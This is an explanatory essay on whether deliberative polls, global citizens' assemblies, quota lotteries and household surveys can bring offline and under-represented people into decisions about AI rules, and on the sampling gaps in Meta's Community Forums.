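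An organiser can check a simulation of missing people against independent survey data, and some of that data already exists. Afrobarometer's surveys cover 39 African countries, so she can use them to check a simulation there, at least on general values. For the other 15 countries in Africa, and for questions about chatbots almost anywhere on the continent, she would first have to find people and ask them.

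## Can deliberative polling correct the gap?

An organiser who reaches a farmer in Malawi may still learn little by asking her how a chatbot should handle political questions, since she may never have used one. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, proposed deliberative polling in 1988 for this kind of situation, because he thought ordinary polls often record opinions people make up on the spot.

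In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a random sample of the population, then invite the same people to an event, usually over a weekend. They give them briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee checks for balance. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, each with a moderator who gives everyone a chance to speak and does not share her own views. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with differing views. Participants do not have to reach agreement on the proposals, and after several rounds of discussions and panels they fill in the same survey again.

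A control group answers both surveys but does not attend. Opinions can shift over a few weeks for other reasons, such as the news, so the organisers calculate

effect of the event = change among participants − change in the control group.

### Uninformed people and missing people

The briefing, discussion and experts in a deliberative poll can help participants who may know little about the subject. Only the random sample helps include people who don't answer surveys. If an organiser replaces it with an online panel, the poll will hear only from panel members, even if every later step is run perfectly.

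Revel and Pénigaud (2025) explain in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider an issue. Fishkin, who developed the method, writes that this requires "a good microcosm as representative as possible in both demographics and attitudes".

The formula for bias gives the same result. Discussion changes the answers of the people reached but not the share of people missing, so it reduces the bias only if it happens to move participants towards the views of those missing.

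### Who came to Meta's forums

Meta has used deliberative polling more than any other AI developer. It calls the events Community Forums and runs them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. The table also includes a forum that Stanford organised for several companies.

| Forum | Countries | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 32 | 6,488 | Bullying in virtual reality |
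| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 | How chatbots should behave |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | AI agents, which act on a user's behalf |
| November 2025 (industry-wide) | India, US | 503 | AI agents |
| November 2025 | India, US | 580 | AI glasses |

The counts differ slightly between sources. The 6,488 comes from Meta, while Stanford reports more than 6,300. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* gives 550 people for the last forum, but Stanford's two national reports add up to 580.

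The 2022 forum had the widest reach. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that 14 survey firms recruited participants, who took part in 23 languages. The target population was the world's social media users, with China the main exception, so it excluded offline people by definition. Support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only virtual spaces rose from 59% to 71%, while support for removing spaces with repeated bullying rose only from 39% to 43%. Meta says the forum directly influenced its decision to offer "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds.

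Landemore wants Meta to turn the forums into a permanent institution on the scale of its AI product, which has about a billion monthly users. This would let far more people discuss AI, but if Meta recruited them through its own products, mostly the same people would still be missing.

The best-documented forum is Meta's from 2023. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that Meta chose the four countries and YouGov recruited from its opt-in panels, so the participants were not a random sample of the population. About 16,300 panel members took the first survey, and a third said they were interested in the event. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and assigned the other 1,502 to the control group. Of those invited, 39% took part, from 32% in Brazil to 44% in Spain. At that rate, inviting everyone who was interested would have brought in about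 13% of the people surveyed.

A weekend of video calls is a much bigger commitment than a fifteen-minute questionnaire. Meta says it provides technology, an internet connection and childcare to participants who need them, which should help some people accept the invitation. But the offer only helps people the polling firm has already found.

### What the control group can show

Chang and colleagues describe the participants as "highly representative" and say that the results apply to each country's general population. As one check, they compared participants' pre-event opinions with the control group's and found them mostly similar in Brazil, Spain and the United States.

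However, everyone in the control group had also joined YouGov's panel and expressed interest in the event. The comparison therefore shows only whether the people who turned up differed from others who were interested, not whether either group resembled the two-thirds who were not interested or people outside the panel. In Germany, participants differed significantly even from these interested controls on 13 of 36 proposals, when chance alone would produce about two. For example, German participants were less willing to let people use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance. They rated this 3.8 out of 10 on average, against 4.8 in the control group.

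The participants' greater experience with AI is a stronger reason for doubt. About 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event. In a survey that summer, the Pew Research Center found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. Pew asked only about ChatGPT, but including similar chatbots can hardly explain a threefold difference. The organisers weighted the American answers by age, gender, education and race, but this would not remove the difference in experience.

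American chatbot users were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely than non-users to support proposals such as unrestricted use, including for romance, so a sample with too many users would overstate support. If users' share of the sample was 40 points too high and the gap in support was 25 points, the forum would have overstated support by 0.40 × 25, or ten points, before deliberation began.

### What discussion changed

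The forums seem to inform people and change their minds. One 2023 proposal would let chatbots use a person's emotional cues to offer support if the person knew about it. In Germany, participants' average rating of this proposal rose by about 0.40 points on a ten-point scale, while the control group's fell by 0.22, so the effect of the event was about 0.62 points.

Across the four countries and 36 proposals, Chang and colleagues found 30 significant effects, while chance alone would produce about seven. Spain had eleven and the United States four. The largest effect was in Brazil, where the event lowered support for using past conversations without telling the user by 1.15 points. In Germany, it raised support for relying mainly on sources from the user's own country by 1.01 points. Changes of this size could affect which rule a developer chooses.

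After discussion, the share of participants who saw AI as having a positive impact on their lives also rose in all eleven national samples from 2023 to 2025, by between 1 percentage point in South Africa and 12 in Turkey. In the World Risk Poll, people without internet access were less optimistic than those with it. Discussion therefore probably moved participants further from what the missing people currently think. The missing people might have moved the same way if they had attended, but there is no way to tell from the forums.

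Attending a forum can even make the few non-users in a sample less typical of non-users in general. During the 2023 forum, the share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose from 60% to 71%, so more than a quarter of the non-users had tried one by the end. Chang and colleagues see this as a sign of curiosity, but it also means the second survey included fewer opinions from people who had never used a chatbot.

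### India and the United States

The 2024 forum moved to countries that AI companies consult less often. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) treats it as five independent deliberations, with 1,033 people in the control groups. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* appears to describe the Indian deliberation. The organisers surveyed 1,068 people, placed 570 in the treatment and control groups, and received 271 completed surveys after the event. Support for letting users select and update what an AI model remembers about them rose by 17.9 points, more than for any other proposal.

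The organisers of the 2025 forum on AI glasses used the same method, platform and questions in India and the United States, so the two countries can be compared directly. In its Indian and American reports (both 2026), the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab calls each group of participants a representative sample of its country's general population.

| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 261 | 319 |
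| Men | 62% | 49% |
| Aged under 35 | 62% | 26% |
| Living in rural areas | 18% | 24% |
| With a university degree | 45% | 34% |
| Want government to decide how people use AI glasses in public (before → after) | 65% → 74% | 32% → 39% |
| Want glasses that decide for themselves when to record (before → after) | 53% → 39% | 18% → 16% |

The American sample roughly resembles the US population, but the Indian sample is more urban and educated than India as a whole, where nearly two-thirds of people live in rural areas and only a small minority of adults have a degree. About a fifth of Indian adults cannot read and write, compared with only 0.5% of the Indian participants, or about one person. The Indian participants deliberated in Hindi, which is the first language of fewer than half of Indians. They were also keen users of AI. Some 37% used it for work or study for one to three hours a day,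 whereas 58% of the American participants did not use it for those purposes at all.

The results also show that discussion can do little to make up for a country's absence. After the event, Indians were 35 points more likely than Americans to want government to decide how people use AI glasses in public. Discussion had moved opinion in the same direction in both countries, by only nine points in India and seven in the United States. A forum of Americans alone could therefore have deliberated and still ended up far from the Indian result.

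The industry-wide forum, held in the same month, included Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, and the people who vetted the briefing included the Collective Intelligence Project and academics from two Indian institutions, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones unless users had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than inferring it from their location or language. This finding is useful to developers because an agent that asks can learn about people whom no survey has reached, although the preference itself comes from 503 people in two countries.

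### Does an AI moderator put people off?

Software moderates the small groups on Stanford's platform. It manages the speaking queue, prompts people who have been quiet, and steps in when someone is rude. This lets Stanford run many groups at once without training a human moderator for each, but it may also affect who agrees to take part.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested this with 1,850 members of an Ipsos online panel in Germany. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans. After each description, they asked how interested the person would be in taking part.

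Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task. This drop was small relative to the average of 3.95 and the standard deviation of about 2 among individual answers, but it was concentrated among people who saw AI as risky or doubted its benefits. People with a favourable view of AI were about as interested in either version. Respondents particularly disliked AI summarising and organising arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising use, but they did not mind it checking facts.

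The experiment measured stated interest, and some people who dislike the idea might still attend. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also note that in another study, people who had tried AI mediation were more satisfied with it than with human mediation. Opinion outside Germany may differ too. Still, even a modest effect is a problem for a forum about AI, because it discourages the people who are most critical of AI. Quotas for age and education would not bring them back. An organiser could offer groups with a human moderator, or at least ask about attitudes to AI in the first survey and check whether the sceptics drop out.

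### Do participants think of people who are not there?

Some supporters of deliberation hope it partly makes up for the people who are absent, because participants who have to justify their views to strangers start to think beyond their own interests. There is some evidence for this. In a series of deliberative polls that Texas electricity companies held in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, although they would have benefited from cleaner air too. In the forum on AI glasses, participants worried about bystanders who might not want to be recorded. They also thought constant recording could be justified for disabled people who need help interpreting their surroundings.

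Bystanders are easy to imagine, however, because everyone is sometimes one. People seem to be worse at considering concerns they don't share. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert (2014), in *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, randomly varied the number of women in small American groups discussing how to distribute money. Men were evidently capable of talking about children, families and the poor, but in groups that decided by majority rule, both men and women did so more when the group included more women. Those groups' decisions were also more generous to the poor.

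Appointing someone to speak for absent people can help. In a Japanese laboratory game, Kamijo and colleagues (2017) had groups choose between a larger payment for themselves and a better outcome for the groups that would play after them. The sustainable option was chosen by 28% of ordinary groups and 60% of groups in which one member was assigned to represent the future players. That representative knew the future players wanted money, but someone speaking for Malawian farmers would need to know much more about what they wanted.

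Even a good sample leaves many small groups without a member of a given minority. If a minority makes up a share s of the participants and the organisers fill groups of ten at random, then

chance that a group has no member of the minority = (1 − s)¹⁰.

In the Indian forum, 4% of participants had at most four years of schooling. At that share, about two-thirds of the groups would have had none of these participants. For a minority of 1%, 90% of groups would have had no member of it. Organisers can recruit extra members of a minority, as they did with Indigenous Australians for a deliberative poll on reconciliation in 2001.

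When a group is absent from a deliberative poll, its votes are missing from the final survey, and nobody describes its circumstances in the discussion or puts its questions to the experts. For example, 79% of the Indian participants supported a proposal that people should decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in private settings. Many added that in shared spaces the wearer should get other people's consent. A live-in maid might have pointed out that she could lose her job by refusing. So few participants had little schooling that quite possibly no discussion group included anyone who could say this from experience. If a maid had raised it, others might well have agreed with her, and the experts could have discussed what protection would work.

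The list of proposals limits what even a well-chosen group can achieve. Revel and Pénigaud point out that participants in a deliberative poll choose among options someone else has defined. Meta decides the scope of its forums, so a problem that affects only people it has never consulted is unlikely to be on the agenda.

### Sampling households in Uganda

Deliberative polls can avoid all of these weaknesses. In 2014, researchers from Makerere University in Kampala and Stanford held polls in Bududa and Butaleja, two rural districts of eastern Uganda prone to landslides and floods (Fishkin, Mayega et al., 2017, *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa*). Interviewers selected households at random and questioned people face to face, so nobody needed an internet connection or had to belong to a survey panel. More than 200 people took part in each district. Many had little schooling, so the organisers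 presented the briefing as a film and held the discussions in local languages.

Participants discussed topics including resettling people from dangerous land and coping with population growth. Fishkin and colleagues report that the participants resembled the population in background and opinions, that many opinions changed, and that more privileged participants did not dominate. These researchers were judging their own project, but its sampling alone makes it much more representative than an online forum that includes about one illiterate person from all of India.

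The Ugandan participants knew about floods and crowded land from experience. A poll about chatbots would first have to give people experience with one, perhaps by letting them ask it their own questions in their own language. A weekend may not be long enough for someone who has never used the internet.

Cost is the more obvious obstacle. Interviewing 200 people twice would cost about $77,000 at the $192 per face-to-face interview that Arletti and colleagues cite, and the organisers would also have to pay for a film, transport, food and moderators. The interviews would probably cost less in Uganda, where interviewers' wages are much lower. A large AI company could easily afford this for one district, but Uganda has more than a hundred districts, and a sample from two of them cannot represent the country.

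A national sample is possible if people are willing to travel. In 2017, before amending its constitution, Mongolia brought 669 randomly selected citizens to the capital for a two-day deliberative poll. About 85% of those invited came, more than twice the rate for Meta's 2023 forum, even though many lived far away and Meta's participants could take part from home. The invitation came from their own government and concerned their own constitution, which probably made it more persuasive than one from a technology company. Mongolia's national statistics office could also draw the sample for the organisers, help that is missing in many of the countries AI companies rarely consult.

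## Can people be reached where no infrastructure exists?

In 2021, a coalition of civil society organisations set up the Global Assembly, trying to bring together a small group that mirrored the world's population, including people who had never used a computer. Its subject was climate change, and its members wrote a declaration for COP26, that year's UN climate conference. Although it wasn't about AI, the assembly is a good test of whether people whom no panel, product or register covers can be recruited, because its organisers started from points on a map.

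### A lottery on a map

The Global Assembly's organisers used a computer to draw 100 points on the globe at random, with NASA population density data making crowded places more likely to be picked. They did not rely on censuses or electoral registers because these often miss refugees, nomads, migrants and homeless people, according to Participedia's *Global Assembly on the Climate & Ecological Crisis* (2022).

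Near each point, the organisers looked for a "community host", a local organisation such as a library, a sports club or a religious group. The host had to find four to six candidates within 200 kilometres, mainly by talking to people in the street and knocking on doors. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* explains that hosts used these methods because they work anywhere and do not favour people with a mobile phone or a formal address. The hosts found 675 candidates. A second lottery then picked one per point, with quotas to make the group resemble the world's population.

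*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, an evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), reports a close match on the traits the organisers recorded.

| | World | Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 49.6% | 50% |
| Aged 60 or over | 18.1% | 17% |
| Never went to school, or left before age 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
| Left school at 20 or later | 16% | 21% |
| Do not think climate change is a global crisis | 33.1% | 32% |

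About 35% of the members were not fully literate, and most earned less than $10 a day. Stanford's online forum on AI glasses had about one participant in India who could not read and write. Eighteen of the 100 points were in China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude and Prolific does not recruit. The points would score about 0.77 by country on the Global Representativeness Index. Global Dialogues scores 0.60 with ten times as many participants.

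A lottery gives everyone a chance, but it leaves most small countries without a member. The points fell in 49 countries, which have about 78% of the world's people. None fell in Malawi, Kenya, Mexico or Japan. Malawi has about 0.26% of the world's population, so its chance of getting at least one of 100 independently drawn points is

1 − (1 − 0.0026)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 23%.

The organisers hope to use 1,000 points one day, which would make the chance about 93%. The lottery also missed Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change.

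### Whom the hosts found

Curato and colleagues interviewed 48 people involved in the assembly, concentrating on members from disadvantaged backgrounds. The evaluators took no part in designing the assembly, but Curato had chaired one of its advisory committees, and her research centre was a founding partner. They were still frank in their report about what went wrong.

The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a candidate, so a host could not put forward a friend, but some did anyway. Members told the evaluators that they knew their hosts from language courses or from working together in civil society organisations. Other hosts invited relatives of their acquaintances.

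The hosts had understandable reasons. Lockdowns made it impossible to knock on doors in many places. Hosts also had little time, and some lived far from their point. A host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street, and hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to invite random people to a political event. Curato and colleagues also ask whether the rule makes sense in a close-knit community, where a host may know everybody.

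Whatever the reason, people with ties to a community organisation had a better chance of becoming candidates, and the near-perfect match in the table does not show this. An assembly on AI could have the same problem. If the host is a digital skills charity, its contacts will probably include many people who have taken its courses and few who have no interest in computers.

A matching sample also did not guarantee a full range of opinion. Almost a third of the members had said they did not think climate change was a global crisis, yet climate denial did not come up in the discussions that Curato and colleagues analysed. Radical criticism of capitalism was also absent. The evaluators suspect that the choice of expert evidence narrowed the debate, because members tended to see the facilitators as teachers and the experts' recorded talks as the main source of knowledge. It is also possible that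 many of those who answered "no" had never thought much about the climate. Most people in a global assembly on AI would know far less about the subject than the experts, so whoever chose the experts would have a lot of influence.

### Sixty-eight hours online

The assembly met by video call for 68 hours between October and December 2021, mostly in groups of four to six. Members did not need their own internet connection, because the hosts were responsible for providing a device, a place to log in and an interpreter.

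Even so, most of the members the evaluators interviewed had trouble connecting. Some travelled at night to places with reliable electricity, and others borrowed generators. Members whose connections failed were cut off from the discussion.

Sessions took place in the late afternoon or evening, which suits people with office jobs. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to meet her host and interpreter, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. In South Asia, a woman's brother-in-law criticised her for coming home late. In a conflict zone in Central Africa, a member asked the interpreter to come to their home to avoid breaking the curfew. People without formal jobs could not take paid leave, and some gave up earnings to attend.

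Every member was due $600, about two months' income for someone on $10 a day. Members in war zones or places with poor connections had to spend some of it on equipment or a safe place to log in. The evaluators recorded isolated cases where members did not receive their money.

The expert material and the instructions for facilitators were in English, and 64% of members needed a translator. Some interpreters reduced a long personal story to one sentence. A South Asian member who understood Hindi noticed that a man interpreting for a woman was giving opinions she had not expressed. The woman counted towards the quotas, but the group was hearing her interpreter's opinions.

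Better translation software would help with Hindi, but probably less with languages that have little text online. Curato and colleagues suggest putting people who share a language in the same group, training interpreters properly, and designing the process around the members in the most difficult circumstances.

Despite all this, 98 of the 99 people who started stayed to the end, according to the organisers' summary, Global Assembly (2022). Retention matters because dropouts can undo the balance that quotas create (*Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, 2025). The hosts probably deserve much of the credit. One bought a member clothes for the video calls, and another gave vitamins to a member who stayed up late for the sessions and got up early for work.

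The hosts were therefore the weak point in recruitment, but also the main reason poor and offline people could take part. Future organisers could have a trained interviewer with no local ties select people at random, then have a host support those who accept.

The project received $972,535 in 2021, or about $9,800 per member, although some of this paid for smaller activities. Payments to members made up about 6% of the total. Much of the rest went toward building a temporary version of the missing infrastructure.

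The organisers think the assembly had little effect on governments. *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Mellier and Wilson, 2023) points to the assembly's weak connection to the UN negotiations and its low media profile. No institution had asked for its advice. An AI company that commissioned such an assembly could promise in advance to answer each recommendation, and could change its model's rules without waiting for nearly 200 governments to agree.

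### The second attempt

A second assembly, on food and climate, met from January to March 2026. Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* reports that it had 105 members from more than 60 countries. It was shorter than the first, at 42 hours, and the organisers had adjusted the lottery. According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, they required at least 60 countries, capped places per country and UN region, and gave slightly more places to countries vulnerable to climate change. They also planned for hosts to recruit five to ten candidates per point, which gives the final draw a larger pool.

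The organisers gave up some proportionality so that more countries would have a member. This is reasonable for a group of about 100 people, which is too small to measure world opinion anyway. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

The members included a fisherman from Indonesia, a smallholder from Uganda and an Indigenous Wayúu man from one of the hungriest parts of Colombia. They agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85% support. Rich Wilson, one of the organisers, reports in *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026) that support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 points during the discussions. He takes this as proof that people can reach agreement when they have time and evidence.

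That may be right, but near-unanimity on such a divisive subject is also a reason to check whom the hosts recruited and what the experts told the members. The Global Citizens' Assembly describes the Colombian member as a Wayúu leader. A lottery can pick a leader by chance, but leaders are also the people a local organisation is most likely to know.

### How a quota lottery works

Both assemblies used a *civic lottery*, which chooses members at random, usually with quotas so that the members resemble the population. National assemblies often begin by posting invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that typically only 2% to 5% volunteer, and that some groups volunteer much more often than others. A simple draw from the volunteers would reproduce this imbalance. *Who Participates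 in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that members of Lisbon's citizens' assembly, which did not use quotas, were more likely to have white-collar jobs and had more formal education.

Quotas correct this, but they make the draw harder to run fairly. Suppose six people volunteer for an assembly of two: three women with degrees, one woman without, one man with a degree and one man without. The quotas require one woman and one man, one of them with a degree and the other without. Only four pairs qualify, because the man without a degree can serve with any of the three women who have one, while the man with a degree can serve only with the woman without one.

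If the organisers give each pair a 25% chance, every volunteer has at least a 25% chance of serving, and the man without a degree has a 75% chance. Each pair contains exactly one of the four women, so the women's chances must add up to 100%, and no other set of probabilities can give the least likely person more than 25%.

Real assemblies have too many possible combinations of members to list. With six candidates at each of 100 points, there are 6¹⁰⁰ ways to choose one from each, a number with 78 digits. Older software instead chose one person at a time, avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. It usually found a valid group but didn't control each volunteer's chance of being selected.

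A fairer method, LEXIMIN, comes from Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*. It works in four steps:

1. Find a few groups that meet every quota.
2. Calculate how likely each group should be, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of serving has as high a chance as possible. Then do the same for the next lowest, and so on.
3. Look for another valid group that would make the chances fairer. If there is one, add it and repeat step 2.
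4. When no new group would help, draw one of the groups at random with the calculated probabilities.

The researchers tested LEXIMIN on the volunteers for ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 places, so the average chance of being picked was 6.4%. The older software gave at least one of them a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. The people the older software almost never picked tended to have several traits that were common among volunteers.

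### Traits that nobody recorded

LEXIMIN can be fair only to people who have already volunteered. A person's overall chance of serving is

chance of serving = chance of an invitation × chance of volunteering if invited × chance of selection from the volunteers.

LEXIMIN controls only the last of these. If a host never invites a person, her chance is zero.

The 2020 paper also tries to correct for uneven volunteering by adjusting people's chances of selection, much as pollsters weight answers. If one kind of person is a fifth as likely to volunteer as another, each volunteer of that kind gets five times the chance of selection. Like weighting, this works only for recorded traits, and only if everyone has some chance of volunteering.

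To set a quota for a trait, an organiser needs to know which candidates have it and how common it is in the population. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) points out that population figures are often missing for combinations of traits. An assembly with the right number of women and of young people may therefore still have too few young women. Candidates usually report their own traits, according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), and some may be able to improve their chances of selection by giving false answers.

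The 2021 assembly had no quota based on how well candidates knew the host. Hosts could have recorded how they knew each candidate, and the final draw could then have favoured strangers. This would not have changed anything at a location where every candidate was a friend of the host.

No assembly can have a quota for every trait. The most useful traits to record are those that affect both who volunteers and what they think. For an assembly on AI, these probably include how often people use AI and whether they trust the companies that make it.

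### Household visits, phone calls and community groups

An assembly lets about 100 people think hard about a subject, but an organiser who wants to know how many Malawians would prefer a blunter chatbot needs a survey. Surveys can also reach people without internet access.

Afrobarometer's interviewers visit randomly selected homes and usually question 1,200 or 2,400 adults per country, in a language the respondent speaks. Nobody has to read, own a phone or belong to anything. The method still misses children, people in prisons and other institutions, and places too dangerous to visit. (Afrobarometer's modest GRI score mostly reflects its similar sample sizes in large and small countries, which weighting can correct.)

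At the $192 per face-to-face interview that Arletti and colleagues cite, the Global Assembly's budget would have paid for about 5,000 interviews. That would have reached 50 times as many people, but for perhaps an hour each instead of 68 hours. The Ugandan deliberative polls combined the two approaches by selecting households at random and then holding discussions.

An AI company could save money by adding questions to an existing survey. Lloyd's Register Foundation did this when it paid for questions about AI and other risks on Gallup's World Poll. There would be room for only a few short questions. An interviewer can read out two brief chatbot replies and ask which is better, but few people could compare four long ones by ear.

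Phone interviews are usually cheaper than in-person ones because nobody has to travel. In an automated voice survey, a recording asks the questions and people answer by pressing keys, so they don't need to read. But many people hang up on a recording, and many in low-income countries don't own a phone. Leo, Morello and colleagues (2015) tested automated calls in Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Mozambique and Zimbabwe and reached poor people reasonably well but too few rural women.

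In Malawi and other countries, interviewers for the World Bank's Listening to Africa programme visited a random sample of households once, handed out mobile phones, and then interviewed the same people regularly by phone. This was cheaper than visiting them for every interview.

Recruiting through community organisations doesn't require a sample. Alongside the main assembly in 2021, anyone could hold a "community assembly" of three to eight hours using the same learning materials. More than 400 organisations registered, and about 1,300 people in at least 41 countries took part. That is about three people per organisation, so many of the organisations probably never held a meeting. People at these meetings can raise problems that nobody at an AI company has thought of, but the meetings can't show how common a view is, and they miss people who have no contact with the host organisations.

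| Route | Who is still missing | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Online panel | People who are offline or outside the panel's countries | About $10 |
| Automated voice calls | People without phones, especially rural women; people who hang up | Low per call, but many calls fail |
| Phone interviews | People without phones | Usually between online and face-to-face |
| Household survey | People in institutions and conflict zones | $192 in one comparison; probably less where wages are low |
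| Community meetings | People without ties to a local organisation | Depends on the host |
| Map lottery and online assembly | Most small countries; people whom hosts do not approach | About $9,800 for 68 hours |

### Starting with a billion users

All the routes that reach offline people take time to organise, and Landemore thinks there may not be enough of it. If the world had a few years, she would hold in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible. Because AI is advancing so fast, Landemore proposes three stages instead:

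1. AI models ask the users of products such as ChatGPT and Gemini what they want from AI, and turn the answers into a draft global constitution within months.
2. People discuss the issues with one another online, with AI facilitators, and revise the draft.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global citizens' assembly, which can approve, amend or replace it.

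The result would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite.

Her best argument is that the realistic alternative to consulting users today is a document written by a company's staff. Consulting users would be quick and cheap, and would include far more people than any company has consulted so far. She also suggests reporting the answers by region so that users in rich countries don't outvote everyone else, but the African results would still come only from Africans with accounts.

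Even a billion answers would not make up for this. Suppose a billion of the world's 5.8 billion adults took part, and support for some rule was 10 percentage points higher among them than among the other 4.8 billion. By the formula for bias, the result would overstate support among all adults by (4.8 ÷ 5.8) × 10, or about eight points. In practice most users would not respond, so self-selection among users would add more error.

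Landemore replies that men wrote the early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this. In Switzerland, the correction took more than a century. The country adopted its federal constitution in 1848, but women could not vote in national elections until 1971. They needed the approval of an all-male electorate, which rejected the change in 1959.

Rules for AI could become difficult to change for other reasons. A developer may use a model trained on the rules to produce training examples for the next model. Businesses come to depend on how the first model behaves. Later participants receive a text to amend, so they may never discuss a subject that the first group didn't raise.

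Landemore is aware of the danger and intends the later stages to replace the draft before it becomes hard to change. However, she makes them conditional on there being enough time, so the stage most likely to include people without AI accounts is also the easiest to drop. It would help if the draft expired unless a global assembly renewed it. Developers could also pay for a household survey while consulting users, and mark the rules on which non-users disagreed.

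### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Landemore wants the UN to convene the final assembly, and a campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI is already pressing the UN to involve the public. The campaign wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, India's Digital Empowerment Foundation and Ugandan Women in AI. In July 2026, it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum, with practical steps for supporting a citizens' track there. The 2026 assembly on food was part of a similar effort by Brazil to give citizens a track in the UN climate talks.

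The campaign is also designing a toolkit for community assemblies on AI. Its September 2026 workshops included one online, one in San Francisco and one in Washington. A toolkit helps a community that already has someone to organise a meeting, but the low turnout per organisation in 2021 suggests that many would also need money and staff.

UN backing could provide some of what the Global Assembly lacked, such as a formal audience for its recommendations and help from national statistics offices in drawing samples. In 2021, regional coordinators in authoritarian countries had to take legal advice on how to pay local hosts, because official approval for such online activities can take at least a year. An assembly with official approval could avoid that delay. But UN backing would also give governments more say over the process, and a government that can approve an assembly can influence who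 attends.
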